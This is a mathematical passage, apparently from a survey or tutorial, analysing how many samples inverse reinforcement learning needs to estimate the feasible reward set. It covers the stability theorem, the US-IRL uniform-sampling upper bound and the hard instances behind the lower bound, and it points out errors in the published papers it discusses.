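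This difference has caused some confusion about the result of Lindner and colleagues (2022). They state their requirement "for each" reward in the set, which reads like a worst case, but Metelli and colleagues (2023) group it with the reference-pair indices. Zhao and colleagues treat it as a worst case and find that the proof then requires more samples by a factor of S.

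## How errors in the estimated dynamics move the set

A learner with finite data can only estimate the transition probabilities, so it computes the feasible set of a slightly different problem. More data bring that problem closer to the true one, but this makes the estimated set more accurate only if similar problems have similar feasible sets. If a tiny change in a probability could change the set a lot, the estimated set might be far from the true one even with an enormous sample.

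Metelli and colleagues (2023) proved that small errors in the transition probabilities never cause the full feasible set to change abruptly. They also found that such errors can cause abrupt changes when the learner considers only certain kinds of reward, including some that are standard in the IRL literature.

### The stability theorem

The theorem compares two IRL problems with the same states, actions and horizon. One has transition probabilities p and expert policy πᴱ, and the other has p̂ and π̂ᴱ, which are usually the learner's estimates. A single number ρ measures how much the problems differ:

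ρ = max over s, a, h of (H − h + 1) × (mₕ(s, a) + Σₛ′ |pₕ(s′ | s, a) − p̂ₕ(s′ | s, a)|).

The sum over next states is the L1 error in the transition probabilities. The term mₕ(s, a) is 1 if only one of the two policies ever plays a in s at stage h, and 0 otherwise, so it marks mismatches in the expert's support (the actions played with positive probability). The factor H − h + 1 is the number of decisions left, and it makes early errors count for more. With the reward distance as the measure of how much two rewards differ, the Hausdorff distance between the two feasible sets is at most

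2ρ / (1 + ρ).

This is at most 2ρ. The feasible set is therefore Lipschitz continuous in the problem, meaning it moves by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the problem. More samples shrink the L1 error at a known rate, so we can use the theorem to convert a number of samples into a guarantee about the set.

Two feasible sets are never more than 1 apart, so the bound is informative only when ρ is below 1. A single mistake about the support raises ρ to at least 1, and such a mistake can in fact move the set by the full distance of 1. Suppose the expert in the two-action example plays a₁ one time in a thousand and the learner never sees the expert play it. The estimated set then contains the reward with r₁(a₀) = 1, r₁(a₁) = −1, r₂(s₊) = 1 and r₂(s₋) = −1. The true policy plays both actions, so a feasible reward must make a₀ and a₁ equally good, and every reward that does so is at least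 1 away from this one.

Metelli and colleagues (2021) had already noticed that a learner needs to identify only one expert action in each state to keep uncertainty about the policy from ruling out feasible rewards, but must identify every action the expert plays to exclude spurious ones.

### The proof

If the supports differ, the bound is at least 1 and there is nothing to prove. Suppose they match, and take any feasible reward r of the true problem, with its penalties A and values V from the explicit form. Keeping A and V but replacing p with p̂ gives a new reward,

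r̃ₕ(s, a) = −Aₕ(s, a) · 1{πᴱₕ(a | s) = 0} + Vₕ(s) − Σₛ′ p̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′).

It has the explicit form for the estimated problem, so it makes the expert optimal there. The two rewards differ only by

r̃ₕ(s, a) − rₕ(s, a) = Σₛ′ (pₕ(s′ | s, a) − p̂ₕ(s′ | s, a)) Vₕ₊₁(s′).

Since Vₕ₊₁ lies between −(H − h) and H − h, the difference is at most H − h times the L1 error, which is no more than ρ. The bound uses the L1 error because it must hold even for a feasible reward that makes all the errors in the probabilities add up.

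The new reward r̃ may not belong to the estimated set, because some of its entries can lie outside the range from −1 to 1. Let ε be the largest absolute difference between r̃ and r in any entry. (In this proof ε is not the target accuracy.) Since r lies between −1 and 1, r̃ lies between −(1 + ε) and 1 + ε. Dividing by 1 + ε gives

r̂ = r̃ / (1 + ε),

which is back within the limits. Dividing a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal, so r̂ belongs to the estimated set. Its distance from r in any entry is

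|r − r̂| = |(r − r̃) + εr| / (1 + ε) ≤ (ε + ε) / (1 + ε) = 2ε / (1 + ε).

This last expression increases with ε, and ε is at most ρ, so the missed-reward gap is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ). Swapping the two problems doesn't change ρ, so the spurious-reward gap has the same bound.

The published proof treats the transition and policy errors together, using the limit on A that is too small by a factor of two. The theorem is still true because that limit matters only when the supports differ, and in that case the bound holds anyway.

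### Why the rescaling is needed

The proofs in two earlier papers end with r̃. This was enough in the 2021 paper, because its feasible set had no limit on the size of rewards, so r̃ always belonged to it. But without a limit, the largest gap between two sets is usually infinite, since multiplying a reward by 1,000 also multiplies its distance from the other set by 1,000. The 2021 guarantee avoids this because it applies only to a pair of reference rewards. A guarantee for the whole set needs a limit, and the reward used in its proof must stay within that limit.

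Lindner and colleagues limited rewards to a fixed range, but they used the same construction, so their new reward can fall outside that range. Metelli and colleagues (2023) give an example with two states and a horizon of 10, in which each estimated transition probability is one minus the true value. All the original rewards lie between −1 and 1, but the new reward r̃ is −9 for one of the expert's actions at the first stage.

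Lindner and colleagues also measure the error about the expert by the difference in action probabilities, but this measure can be far too small. Suppose there is only one decision, with a reward of 1 for one action and 0 for the other. This reward function is feasible if the expert never plays the worse action. If the expert plays it 1% of the time, the two rewards must be equal, so the nearest feasible reward function is 0.5 away, while their bound gives 0.01. The mistake comes from subtracting one upper bound from another in the proof.

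### The theorem applied to the two-action example

When the learner in the two-action example estimates 0.5 instead of 0.6, the probabilities of s₊ and s₋ are each off by 0.1, so the L1 error is 0.2. Two decisions are left at the first stage, so ρ = 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and the bound is 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57. The missed-reward gap was only 0.1, and the spurious-reward gap, which determines the Hausdorff distance, was about 0.167.

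We can apply the construction to the spurious reward behind that distance. This reward belongs to the estimated set, so we replace the estimated probabilities with the true ones. The reward has values V₁(s₀) = 1, V₂(s₊) = −1 and V₂(s₋) = 1, and the penalty on a₁ is zero. Under the true probabilities, the average of V₂ after a₀ is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, so the new reward for a₀ is 1 − (−0.2) = 1.2.

| Reward | r₁(a₀) | r₁(a₁) | r₂(s₊) | r₂(s₋) | In the true set? |
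|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the estimated set | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | No |
| With the true probabilities | 1.2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | No, above the limit |
| Cut off at 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | No |
| Divided by 1.2 | 1 | 0.83 | −0.83 | 0.83 | Yes, on the boundary |

Cutting off the excess doesn't work, because it restores the original reward. Dividing all four numbers by 1.2 keeps their proportions, so a₀ remains optimal. The largest change from the original reward is 0.167, so in this case the construction gives a nearest feasible reward.

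The bound is more than three times the true distance for two reasons. One is that ρ multiplies the L1 error by 2, the number of decisions left at the first stage, although an error in the transition affects only the one decision after it. The largest change ε is therefore 0.2, not 0.4, which alone lowers the bound to 0.33.

The remaining factor of two comes from adding the largest effect of changing the probabilities to the largest effect of rescaling. In the table, these effects cancel for a₀, whose reward goes up to 1.2 and back down to 1. The other three entries change only through rescaling. The effects add up for some rewards in the true set, such as r₁(a₀) = 1, r₁(a₁) = 0, r₂(s₊) = −1 and r₂(s₋) = 1, where the construction lowers r₁(a₀) from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.67. However, this reward already belongs to the estimated set, so the construction didn't need to change it.

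A longer horizon does make errors in the dynamics more harmful, however. Suppose the agent stays in s₊ or s₋ for 19 further stages instead of one, with a reward of 1 per stage in s₊ and −1 in s₋. Under the true dynamics, a₀ then gains 0.1 × 38 = 3.8 from reaching s₊ more often, which makes it optimal even with r₁(a₀) = −1 and r₁(a₁) = 1. The estimated set still requires r₁(a₀) to be at least r₁(a₁), so the nearest reward in that set is 1 away from this one. With a horizon of 20, an error of 0.1 in one probability can therefore leave the learner no better off than with no data.

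### Rewards that depend only on the state

The proof corrects for errors in p by adjusting the reward of each action at each stage separately. Many IRL methods don't allow this. For example, Ng and Russell, and later Abbeel and Ng, used rewards that depend on the state but not the action. Metelli and colleagues (2023) show that the feasible set can jump under this restriction, using an example much like the two-action one.

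Suppose the expert's action a₀ leads to s₊ with probability 0.5 + η, where η is a small positive number, and a₁ leads there with probability 0.5. Let x be the reward for being in s₀ at the first stage, whichever action the agent takes. The expert's choice is optimal when

x + (0.5 + η) r₂(s₊) + (0.5 − η) r₂(s₋) ≥ x + 0.5 r₂(s₊) + 0.5 r₂(s₋).

The x cancels, and so do the halves, leaving

η (r₂(s₊) − r₂(s₋)) ≥ 0, or r₂(s₊) ≥ r₂(s₋).

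Now suppose the learner's estimate for a₀ is 0.5 − η. The same steps give

−η (r₂(s₊) − r₂(s₋)) ≥ 0, or r₂(s₊) ≤ r₂(s₋).

The inequality has reversed, so the estimated set contains only rewards with r₂(s₊) ≤ r₂(s₋). The reward with r₂(s₊) = 1 and r₂(s₋) = −1 belongs to the true set. If neither value changes by more than t, moving this reward into the estimated set requires 1 − t ≤ −1 + t, so t is at least 1. The two sets are therefore 1 apart, the largest possible distance, whatever the size of η. If the estimate is exactly 0.5, both actions have the same consequences and every state-only reward is feasible.

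The paper's main text reverses the inequality for the estimated set. The appendix has the correct inequality but swaps the two sample rewards. Neither error affects the conclusion.

With η = 0.001, the L1 error is 0.004 and ρ is 0.008, so the full feasible set moves by less than 0.016. Raising r₁(a₀) slightly above r₁(a₁) compensates for the error. This adjustment is impossible with a state-only reward, which is the same for both actions.

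### Rewards that stay the same at every stage

Another common restriction is that rewards are time-homogeneous, so an action in a given state earns the same reward at every stage. Suppose there are two stages, and in state s₀ the expert plays a₀ at the first stage and a₁ at the second. Let u and w be the rewards for a₀ and a₁ in s₀. The action a₀ keeps the agent in s₀ with probability 0.5 + η, and a₁ does so with probability 0.5. Otherwise the agent moves to s₁, where the only available action earns reward z.

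The expert's choice at the second stage requires w ≥ u. At the first stage it requires

u + (0.5 + η) w + (0.5 − η) z ≥ w + 0.5 w + 0.5 z,

which simplifies to w − u ≤ η (w − z). Together these conditions give

0 ≤ w − u ≤ η (w − z),

so w must be at least z. The expert prefers a₁ at the second stage, and the only reason to play a₀ at the first is that it keeps the agent in s₀ more often. That reason makes sense only if s₀ is at least as good a place to be as s₁.

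If the learner's estimate is 0.5 − η, the same calculation requires z to be at least w. The reward with u = w = 1 and z = −1 belongs to the true set, and the nearest reward in the estimated set is 1 away. Metelli and colleagues use z = 0.5 and obtain a distance of at least 1/4, which still rules out Lipschitz continuity. (Their main text assigns the rewards to the two actions in the wrong order.) A reward that could vary by stage would avoid the jump, because a small bonus for a₀ at only the first stage would explain the expert's choice.

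### Rewards with a minimum margin

Some methods consider only rewards under which every action the expert doesn't play is worse than the expert's action by at least some margin β > 0. This rules out the zero reward. In the two-action example, the largest possible margin is 2.2, achieved by the reward with r₁(a₀) = 1, r₁(a₁) = −1, r₂(s₊) = 1 and r₂(s₋) = −1. If the learner estimates 0.5 instead of 0.6, the second-stage rewards no longer affect the comparison between the two actions, and the largest possible margin falls to 2. With β = 2.1, the estimated set is therefore empty even though the true set is not.

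With a longer horizon, smaller errors have the same effect. If a₀ leads to s₊ with probability 0.5 + η and the agent stays there until the end, the largest margin is 2 + 2η(H − 1). This is at least 4 when H ≥ 1 + 1/η, but if the probability is estimated as 0.5, the margin still cannot exceed 2. So for any η > 0, there is a horizon at which a margin of 3 is achievable in the true problem but impossible in the estimated one.

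Two details of the published example need correcting. It uses an estimate of 0.5 − η, which allows the same margin as 0.5 + η because s₊ and s₋ can swap roles. Its definition lets an unplayed action tie with the expert's, so the estimated set always contains the zero reward and isn't empty. With an estimate of 0.5, however, the set contains only rewards that produce ties, and its distance from the true set is 1.

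The proof fails here at the rescaling step. Replacing p with p̂ leaves the penalties A unchanged, so the margin still holds, but dividing by 1 + ε shrinks the penalties and may bring them below β. The problem is therefore serious only when β is close to the largest margin the environment allows. In the two-action example with β = 0.5, estimating 0.5 instead of 0.6 moves the set by only 0.2.

### Fewer candidates can require more samples

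Restricting the rewards makes the feasible set easier to estimate for some problems. In the state-only example with a true probability of 0.6, the learner only needs to find out that a₀ leads to s₊ more often than a₁ does. If it already knows that a₁ leads there half the time, about 130 draws are enough to establish this with 99% confidence, and the estimated set is then exactly right.

In the worst case, restricting rewards to state-only functions makes estimation harder. The state-only sets for probabilities 0.5 + η and 0.5 − η are 1 apart, so an estimate less than 0.5 from one is more than 0.5 from the other. Any algorithm guaranteed to have an error below 0.5 must therefore distinguish the two problems. For probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, this takes roughly 680,000 draws at 95% confidence, and making η ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. Since η can be arbitrarily small,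 no fixed number of samples is enough for every problem in the class. The full feasible set avoids this difficulty because the stability theorem holds for every problem with the same S, A and H.

Metelli and colleagues conclude only that a learner can't recover the restricted sets efficiently by estimating the transition model. They add that state-only rewards may still be learnable in some other sense. They also describe a 2019 analysis by Komanduru and Honorio, who aim to find one state-only reward with a margin of at least β. Their bound on the number of episodes grows as 1/β². In the example above, no state-only reward has a margin above 2η, so a nearly tied problem requires many episodes under this bound too.

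The effect of the jump depends on how the learned reward is used. Suppose the true reward is 1 at s₊ and −1 at s₋, and the learned reward has these values swapped. An agent trained on the learned reward in the original environment chooses a₁ instead of a₀ and loses only 2η, because the two actions are almost identical. In a new environment where one action always leads to s₊ and the other always leads to s₋, the agent would choose the action that leads to s₋ and lose 2.

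## Uniform sampling and the upper bound

The stability theorem reduces estimating the feasible set to estimating transition probabilities. If the learner knows the expert's policy, the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets is at most 2H times the largest L1 error in the transition estimates for any state, action and stage. An L1 error of at most ε/(2H) everywhere therefore keeps the distance within ε. Metelli and colleagues (2023) prove their upper bound with a simple algorithm that queries every state, action and stage equally often until the estimates reach this accuracy.

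### The algorithm

The algorithm is US-IRL, short for UniformSampling-IRL. It takes ε and δ as inputs and repeats four steps:

1. Query the generative model once at every state, action and stage. This costs SAH samples.
2. Update the estimates p̂ₕ(s′ | s, a), each of which is the fraction of queries at s, a and h that led to s′.
3. Compute a confidence width for every state, action and stage. The width limits how far errors in that entry can move the feasible set.
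4. Stop if every width is at most ε. Otherwise, start another round.

The final estimates and the expert's policy together define the estimated set. After n rounds, the width at stage h is

Cₕ = 2√2 · (H − h + 1) · √(β(n)/n), where

β(n) = log(SAH/δ) + (S − 1) · log(e(1 + n/(S − 1))).

The logarithms are natural. The width shrinks roughly as 1/√n because β(n) grows only logarithmically.

The width depends on the number of rounds but not on which next states the learner observes, so one can calculate before the first query when US-IRL will stop. Assuming that the policy is known makes little difference if the expert is deterministic, because the first round of queries would reveal the policy.

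### From widths to a number of samples

The proof that US-IRL is (ε, δ)-PAC combines three inequalities. One, which Jonsson and colleagues proved in 2020, concerns the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the estimated and true probabilities,

KL(p̂, p) = Σₛ′ p̂(s′) log(p̂(s′)/p(s′)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this divergence is at most β(n)/n for every state, action, stage and number of rounds. By Pinsker's inequality, the L1 error is then at most √(2 KL), which is at most √(2β(n)/n). Multiplying this bound by the stability theorem's factor of 2(H − h + 1) gives Cₕ. So once every width is at most ε, the estimated set is within ε of the true one.

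The first stage has the largest width, so it determines when the algorithm stops. Setting C₁ ≤ ε and solving for n gives

n ≥ 8H²β(n)/ε².

Up to logarithmic factors, β(n) is log(1/δ) + S. Each of the SAH entries needs n samples, so the total is on the order of

H³SA/ε² × (log(1/δ) + S),

which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

Suppose there are 20 states, 4 actions and 10 stages, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Then H³SA/ε² is 8 million and log(1/δ) + S is about 23, so the formula gives about 1.8 × 10⁸ samples. US-IRL actually takes about a hundred times as many. It stops after 23.6 million rounds of 800 queries, or 19 billion samples. The constant 8 accounts for part of the difference, and the logarithmic factors contribute another factor of about 13. The explicit bound in the theorem is looser still, at 35 billion. (The published definition of the width has an extra 2 under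 the square root. With that width the algorithm would need 40 billion samples, more than the theorem allows, and the proof uses the version given here.)

| Rounds | Samples | Width at stage 1 | Width at stage 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800,000 | 9.1 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 80 million | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 1 million | 800 million | 0.43 | 0.043 |
| 10 million | 8 billion | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 23.6 million | 19 billion | 0.10 | 0.010 |

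A learner can achieve a distance of 1 without any data, so the guarantee is useful only once the width at stage 1 falls below 1. This takes about 160,000 rounds, or 128 million samples.

Doubling the number of states to 40 multiplies the 1.8 × 10⁸ by about 3.7, because there are twice as many entries and the bracket grows from 23 to 43. US-IRL then takes 4.0 times as many samples. Raising the confidence by lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 adds less than 2% to the number of samples.

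### When the dynamics are the same at every stage

If the transition probabilities don't change between stages, queries at different stages are draws from the same distribution. US-IRL then pools them. It still needs about 8H²β/ε² samples for each distribution, but there are only SA distributions to estimate instead of SAH. The total becomes

H²SA/ε² × (log(1/δ) + S),

again up to logarithmic factors. In the example, this reduces 19 billion samples to 1.9 billion.

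The two remaining factors of H, which pooling can't remove, come from the size of the value function. An error in the probabilities at the first stage can affect the rewards of all later stages, so the permitted L1 error shrinks as 1/H and the number of samples grows as H².

### Where the extra factor of S comes from

One factor of S in the total is the number of states to query. The other, inside the bracket, comes from requiring the estimate to be accurate for all feasible rewards at once.

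In the explicit form of a feasible reward, the transition probabilities appear only in the average value of the next state, Σₛ′ pₕ(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′). Suppose V is fixed before the data arrive and lies between −H and H. Each query then gives the learner one draw of the number V(s′). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random numbers, keeps the error in the estimated average below

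H · √(2 log(2/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of possible next states doesn't appear, because the accuracy of the average depends on the range of the numbers and on how many draws there are.

The Hausdorff distance doesn't allow V to be fixed in advance. As in the earlier example with 100 next states, the worst V makes all the errors in the probabilities add up, so the error in the average is H times the L1 error. If the S next states are equally likely, each estimated probability is typically off by about 0.8/√(Sn), so the L1 error is about 0.8 · √(S/n). To keep the L1 error constant, n must grow in proportion to S.

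Ordinary IRL methods can have this problem too. Suppose two actions lead to the same 20 states with equal probabilities, and the learner looks for the reward that makes the expert's action look better by the widest margin. The estimated probabilities of the two actions will differ slightly by chance, so the learner picks a reward of 1 in the states that the expert's action seems to reach more often and −1 in the others. This reward fits the sampling errors, so they add up instead of cancelling.

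### Why S and log(1/δ) add

The form of β(n) follows from a counting argument. After n draws, the estimate p̂ is a histogram with S bars, and there are at most (e(1 + n/(S − 1)))^(S − 1) possible histograms. The probability of seeing any particular one is at most exp(−n · KL(p̂, p)). The chance that the divergence exceeds x is therefore at most

(e(1 + n/(S − 1)))^(S − 1) × exp(−nx).

Setting this equal to δ and taking logarithms gives

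nx = log(1/δ) + (S − 1) · log(e(1 + n/(S − 1))).

The number of histograms multiplies the probability, so its logarithm is added to log(1/δ). Replacing δ with δ/(SAH), to cover all entries at once, gives β(n). This argument works for one value of n at a time. An algorithm that uses its data to decide when to stop needs a bound that holds for all values of n simultaneously, which Jonsson and colleagues provide.

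Metelli and colleagues note that they chose this inequality because a more naive use of Weissman and colleagues' 2003 inequality for the L1 error would give S · log(1/δ) instead of the sum S + log(1/δ). With the product, raising the confidence would take S times as many extra samples.

However, the older inequality also gives a sum if it is not simplified. The L1 error is the largest value of Σₛ′ σ(s′)(p̂(s′) − p(s′)) over all 2ˢ ways of setting each σ(s′) to 1 or −1. By Hoeffding's inequality, each of these sums exceeds x with probability at most exp(−nx²/2), so the L1 error exceeds x with probability at most 2ˢ · exp(−nx²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives

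nx²/2 = S log 2 + log(1/δ).

The product appears only when the right side is replaced with the larger but simpler expression S · log(2/δ).

Each of these inequalities gives a total of 8H³SA/ε² times a different factor. The table lists the totals for the example, with a very small δ for comparison.

| Guarantee | Factor | Samples, δ = 0.05 | Samples, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One V fixed in advance | log(2SAH/δ) | 0.7 billion | 1.9 billion |
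| Every V, L1 inequality | S log 2 + log(SAH/δ) | 1.5 billion | 2.8 billion |
| Every V, simplified L1 inequality | S · log(2SAH/δ) | 13 billion | 39 billion |
| Every V, KL inequality | β(n) | 19 billion | 20 billion |

The KL inequality is better than the simplified one only when δ is small. At δ = 0.05 it requires the most samples of the four, because its logarithmic term multiplies S − 1 by about 15. US-IRL doesn't need a guarantee for all values of n, since its stopping time doesn't depend on the data. A learner could fix the number of rounds in advance, use the unsimplified L1 inequality, and get the same accuracy and confidence with 1.5 billion samples. The rate would be the same except for smaller logarithmic factors.

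### The earlier rate for a reference pair

Metelli and colleagues (2021) had already analysed uniform sampling for discounted problems, using the weaker index that compares a reference pair of rewards. Their widths come from Hoeffding's inequality. When the original and new environments have the same discount factor γ, the number of samples is on the order of

SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

for rewards of size at most 1. With 1/(1 − γ) in place of the horizon, this is roughly H⁴SA/ε², with no extra factor of S.

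The fourth power of H seems worse than the H² in the 2023 rate for time-homogeneous problems, but the two papers measure errors differently. The 2021 paper requires accuracy ε in Q-values, while the 2023 bound is for accuracy ε in rewards. Guaranteeing ε in Q-values through the reward distance requires accuracy ε/H in rewards, which multiplies the 2023 rate by H². On the same scale, the rates are therefore H⁴SA/ε² for a reference pair and

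H⁴SA/ε² × (log(1/δ) + S)

for the whole set. With the numbers from the example, these are 8 × 10⁷ and 1.8 × 10⁹, before constants and logarithms.

The lower rate relies on Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed V. The inequality doesn't apply directly if the reference reward from the estimated set is the one an IRL algorithm returns, because that reward depends on the data, as in the widest-margin example. The guarantee for the whole set covers any reward an algorithm might return.

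Lindner and colleagues, who also proposed the exploration algorithm AceIRL, obtained H⁵SA/ε² for uniform sampling with a finite horizon. They attribute the additional factor of H to rewards that can change from stage to stage, but such rewards need not require more samples. The 2023 rate for time-homogeneous dynamics allows these rewards and still grows only as H⁴ when converted to Q-values, at least if the expert's policy is known. Lindner and colleagues pool samples from all stages to estimate the transition probabilities, but they compute their confidence widths from the number of samples in only one stage.

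The 2021 paper also compares its rate with the rate for ordinary reinforcement learning with a generative model, where SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples are necessary and sufficient up to logarithmic factors. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a careful bound on the variance of the next state's value removes a factor of 1/(1 − γ). Metelli and colleagues doubted that this approach would work for IRL, because V is unknown and the learner collects its data in one environment but uses the reward in another.

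### Sampling some entries more than others

Uniform sampling has the best possible worst-case rate, but it wastes many samples. In the example, the width at stage 10 falls below 0.1 after about 160,000 rounds, yet US-IRL keeps querying that stage for another 23 million rounds. If the learner stopped querying each entry once its width reached ε, it would need less than 40% of the samples. The savings would not change the rate, because the sum of the squares from 1 to H still grows as H³.

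Adapting the sampling to the particular problem can reduce the number of samples further. The 2021 paper's algorithm, TRAVEL, assigns each new batch of samples to the states and actions where errors could most affect the policies that still seem good, so clearly bad actions need fewer samples. On a chain of six states with ten actions, uniform sampling did better at first, but TRAVEL reached nearly optimal performance with less than half as many samples.

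Lindner and colleagues later compared uniform sampling with a modified version of TRAVEL in two other environments. They counted the samples each method needed to find a policy with a regret below 0.4, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is the worst possible policy. Uniform sampling needed about 1,900 samples in one environment and 1,980 in the other, while TRAVEL needed 1,560 and 1,120. With batches four times as large, TRAVEL needed 4,000 in both, because it could adapt less often. These numbers are in the thousands instead of billions partly because the methods only had to find a reasonably good policy under one reward, not accurately estimate every feasible reward.

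## The lower bound and its two hard constructions

TRAVEL needs fewer samples than uniform sampling on some problems, so a cleverer algorithm might seem able to beat US-IRL on all of them. The lower bound of Metelli and colleagues (2023) rules this out. For every (ε, δ)-PAC algorithm, there is an IRL problem on which the average number of queries is at least of order

H³SA/ε² × (log(1/δ) + S)

if the transition probabilities may change between stages, and at least of order

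H²SA/ε² × (log(1/δ) + S)

if they may not. The theorem uses the reward distance and applies when ε ≤ 1/64, δ ≤ 1/32, S ≥ 9, A ≥ 2 and H ≥ 12. It gives the learner the expert's policy for free, so a learner who has to find out the policy as well can't do better. US-IRL matches both rates up to logarithmic factors.

In the bracket, S is larger than log(1/δ) unless δ is below e⁻ˢ, which for 20 states is a failure probability of about two in a billion. The time-inhomogeneous bound therefore grows as H³S²A/ε² at ordinary confidence levels and as H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² when δ is extremely small. Reward-free exploration has the same two regimes.

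Each term comes from a separate family of hard problems. A PAC algorithm has to work on both families, so in the worst case it needs at least as many samples as the larger of the two bounds, which is at least half their sum.

### One hidden action

In the family of problems that gives the log(1/δ) term, every episode begins in a start state and passes through a branching state to one of S − 4 middle states, chosen with equal probability. From there it moves to s₊ or s₋ and stays there until the end. The expert always plays a₀.

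In the base problem, every action in every middle state leads to s₊ with probability 1/2. Each of the other problems has one exception, an action a⋆ other than a₀ that leads to s₊ with probability 1/2 + ε′ when taken in one middle state s⋆ at one stage h⋆. The bound holds even if the learner knows everything about the family except whether there is an exception and where it is.

Let m = H − h⋆ be the number of stages left after the choice in s⋆, and let g₊ and g₋ be the total rewards for spending those stages in s₊ and s₋. Write r(a₀) and r(a⋆) for the immediate rewards in s⋆ at stage h⋆. In the base problem, a₀ is at least as good as a⋆ when

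r(a₀) + ½g₊ + ½g₋ ≥ r(a⋆) + ½g₊ + ½g₋, or r(a₀) ≥ r(a⋆).

In the problem with the exception, the condition is

r(a₀) + ½g₊ + ½g₋ ≥ r(a⋆) + (½ + ε′)g₊ + (½ − ε′)g₋, or r(a₀) ≥ r(a⋆) + ε′(g₊ − g₋).

The two feasible sets are furthest apart for rewards that make s₊ the worse state. Let the reward be −1 per stage in s₊ and 1 per stage in s₋, so that g₊ − g₋ = −2m. Then a⋆ leads slightly more often to the worse state, so the expert is right to avoid a⋆ even if its immediate reward is up to 2ε′m higher. The reward with r(a⋆) = 1 and r(a₀) = 1 − 2ε′m is therefore feasible in the problem with the exception.

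It isn't feasible in the base problem, where r(a₀) must be at least r(a⋆). Changing the rewards in s₊ and s₋ doesn't help, because they cancel. The cheapest correction lowers r(a⋆) by ε′m and raises r(a₀) by the same amount, so that both equal 1 − ε′m. The two sets are thus at least

ε′(H − h⋆)

apart. For example, suppose 10 stages are left and ε′ = 0.02. After a⋆ the agent expects 10 × (0.48 − 0.52) = −0.4, and after a₀ it expects 0, so r(a⋆) = 1 and r(a₀) = 0.6 make the two actions equally good. In the base problem both rewards would have to move to 0.8. A shift of 0.02 in one probability has moved the set by 0.2.

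In their preprint, Metelli and colleagues call a₀'s reward x and a⋆'s reward y in this calculation, then require y ≥ x. Taken literally, this would make the expert's action the worse one. With the labels swapped, as in the published version, the rest of the calculation is correct and the gap is the same.

A learner with accuracy ε must distinguish two problems whose feasible sets are 2ε apart, so the proof uses the smallest ε′ that gives this separation, ε′ = 2ε/(H − h⋆). When many stages are left, this is of order ε/H, so the learner has to detect a smaller shift as the horizon grows.

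### From the gap to a number of samples

If the feasible reward sets of two problems are more than 2ε apart, no estimate can be within ε of both. Any PAC algorithm can therefore be used to tell the two problems apart, by choosing the one whose set is closer to the estimate. This choice is wrong with probability at most δ in either problem.

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits how good such a test can be. For any two distributions P and Q and any event E,

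P(E) + Q(not E) ≥ ½ exp(−KL(P, Q)).

Here P and Q are the distributions of all the data the algorithm receives in the base problem and in the problem with the exception, and E is the event that the test reports an exception. The left side is the sum of the two error probabilities, so it is at most 2δ.

The two problems differ only in what happens after a⋆ in s⋆ at stage h⋆, and all other queries carry no information about which is the true one. The divergence for the whole run is therefore N times the divergence for one informative sample, where N is the average number of queries to that triple of state, action and stage in the base problem. One such sample contributes

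−½ log(1 − 4ε′²),

which is about 2ε′². The published proof uses the looser bound 8ε′². Substituting it gives 2δ ≥ ½ exp(−8ε′²N), and solving for N gives

N ≥ log(1/(4δ)) / (8ε′²).

When δ is at most 1/16, log(1/(4δ)) is at least half of log(1/δ), so stating the result with log(1/δ) weakens the bound by at most a factor of two. With ε′ = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives a minimum of about 1,000 queries. Using the exact divergence would raise this to about 4,000.

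That is the cost of checking one triple. The exception could be at any triple, and N always refers to the same base problem, so the requirements add up. Let L be the number of stages at which an exception can occur. There are (S − 4)(A − 1)L possible triples. The stages run from 3 to L + 2, so at least H − L − 2 stages are always left afterwards. Metelli and colleagues use the same ε′ = 2ε/(H − L − 2) at every stage, and their total for the base problem is

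(S − 4)(A − 1)L × (H − L − 2)²/(32ε²) × log(1/(4δ)).

The problem that requires many samples here is the one with no hidden exception. The algorithm has to query every triple many times before it can rule out an exception. A query to one triple gives no information about the others, so choosing queries cleverly doesn't help.

### The delayed start and the third factor of H

Two of the three factors of H come from ε′, which is of order ε/H and appears in the sample count as 1/ε′². The third comes from L.

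In the time-homogeneous case, L = 1 and the total grows as H²SA log(1/δ)/ε². As published, the construction doesn't quite fit this case, because a⋆ is exceptional only at stage 3. We can repair it by letting a⋆ have the same effect at every stage. Samples from all stages then provide evidence about the same probability, and the sum runs over state-action pairs.

In the time-inhomogeneous case, Metelli and colleagues delay the agent in the start state. At each stage before L, it stays there with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to the branching state, and at stage L it has to leave. The agent can therefore arrive in a middle state at any of L different stages. A learner has to check each stage separately, because the probabilities at one stage give no information about those at another. Setting L to H/2 gives about H/2 stages to check and leaves about H/2 stages for the effect of the choice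 to build up. The product L(H − L − 2)² is then roughly H³/8.

A longer delay creates more places where the exception could be but makes each exception easier to detect. A delay of about a third of the horizon is the best compromise. For ten states, four actions, a horizon of 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the total above is about 116,000 samples with a delay of L = 10, 156,000 with L = 6, and 52,000 without a delay.

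With a generative model, the delay isn't strictly necessary. The learner can query any stage directly, and the full feasible set requires the expert to be optimal in every state at every stage, even those an episode can't reach. The exception could be at any stage in the first half of the episode. The start state makes these stages reachable, which matters for learners that can only play whole episodes. Metelli and colleagues note that their construction extends to such learners if a tree of states replaces the branching state, although this requires a weaker reward distance.

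### Many possible next states

Each query in the first family has only two possible outcomes, so the learner estimates one probability per triple. The extra factor of S requires problems in which a single query can lead to many states.

The second family has K middle states and K final states, where K = (S − 2)/2. The expert's action a₀ leads from any middle state to each final state with probability 1/K. Every other action has a hidden pattern v of K signs, half of them +1 and half −1, and leads to final state k with probability

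(1 + ε′vₖ)/K.

It therefore makes half of the final states slightly more likely than the others. Which half can differ for every middle state, action and stage. As before, the agent stays in the final state it reaches, and the expert always plays a₀.

Take one action a⋆ in one middle state at one stage, with m stages left, and let gₖ be the total reward for spending those stages in final state k. The expert's action is at least as good as a⋆ when

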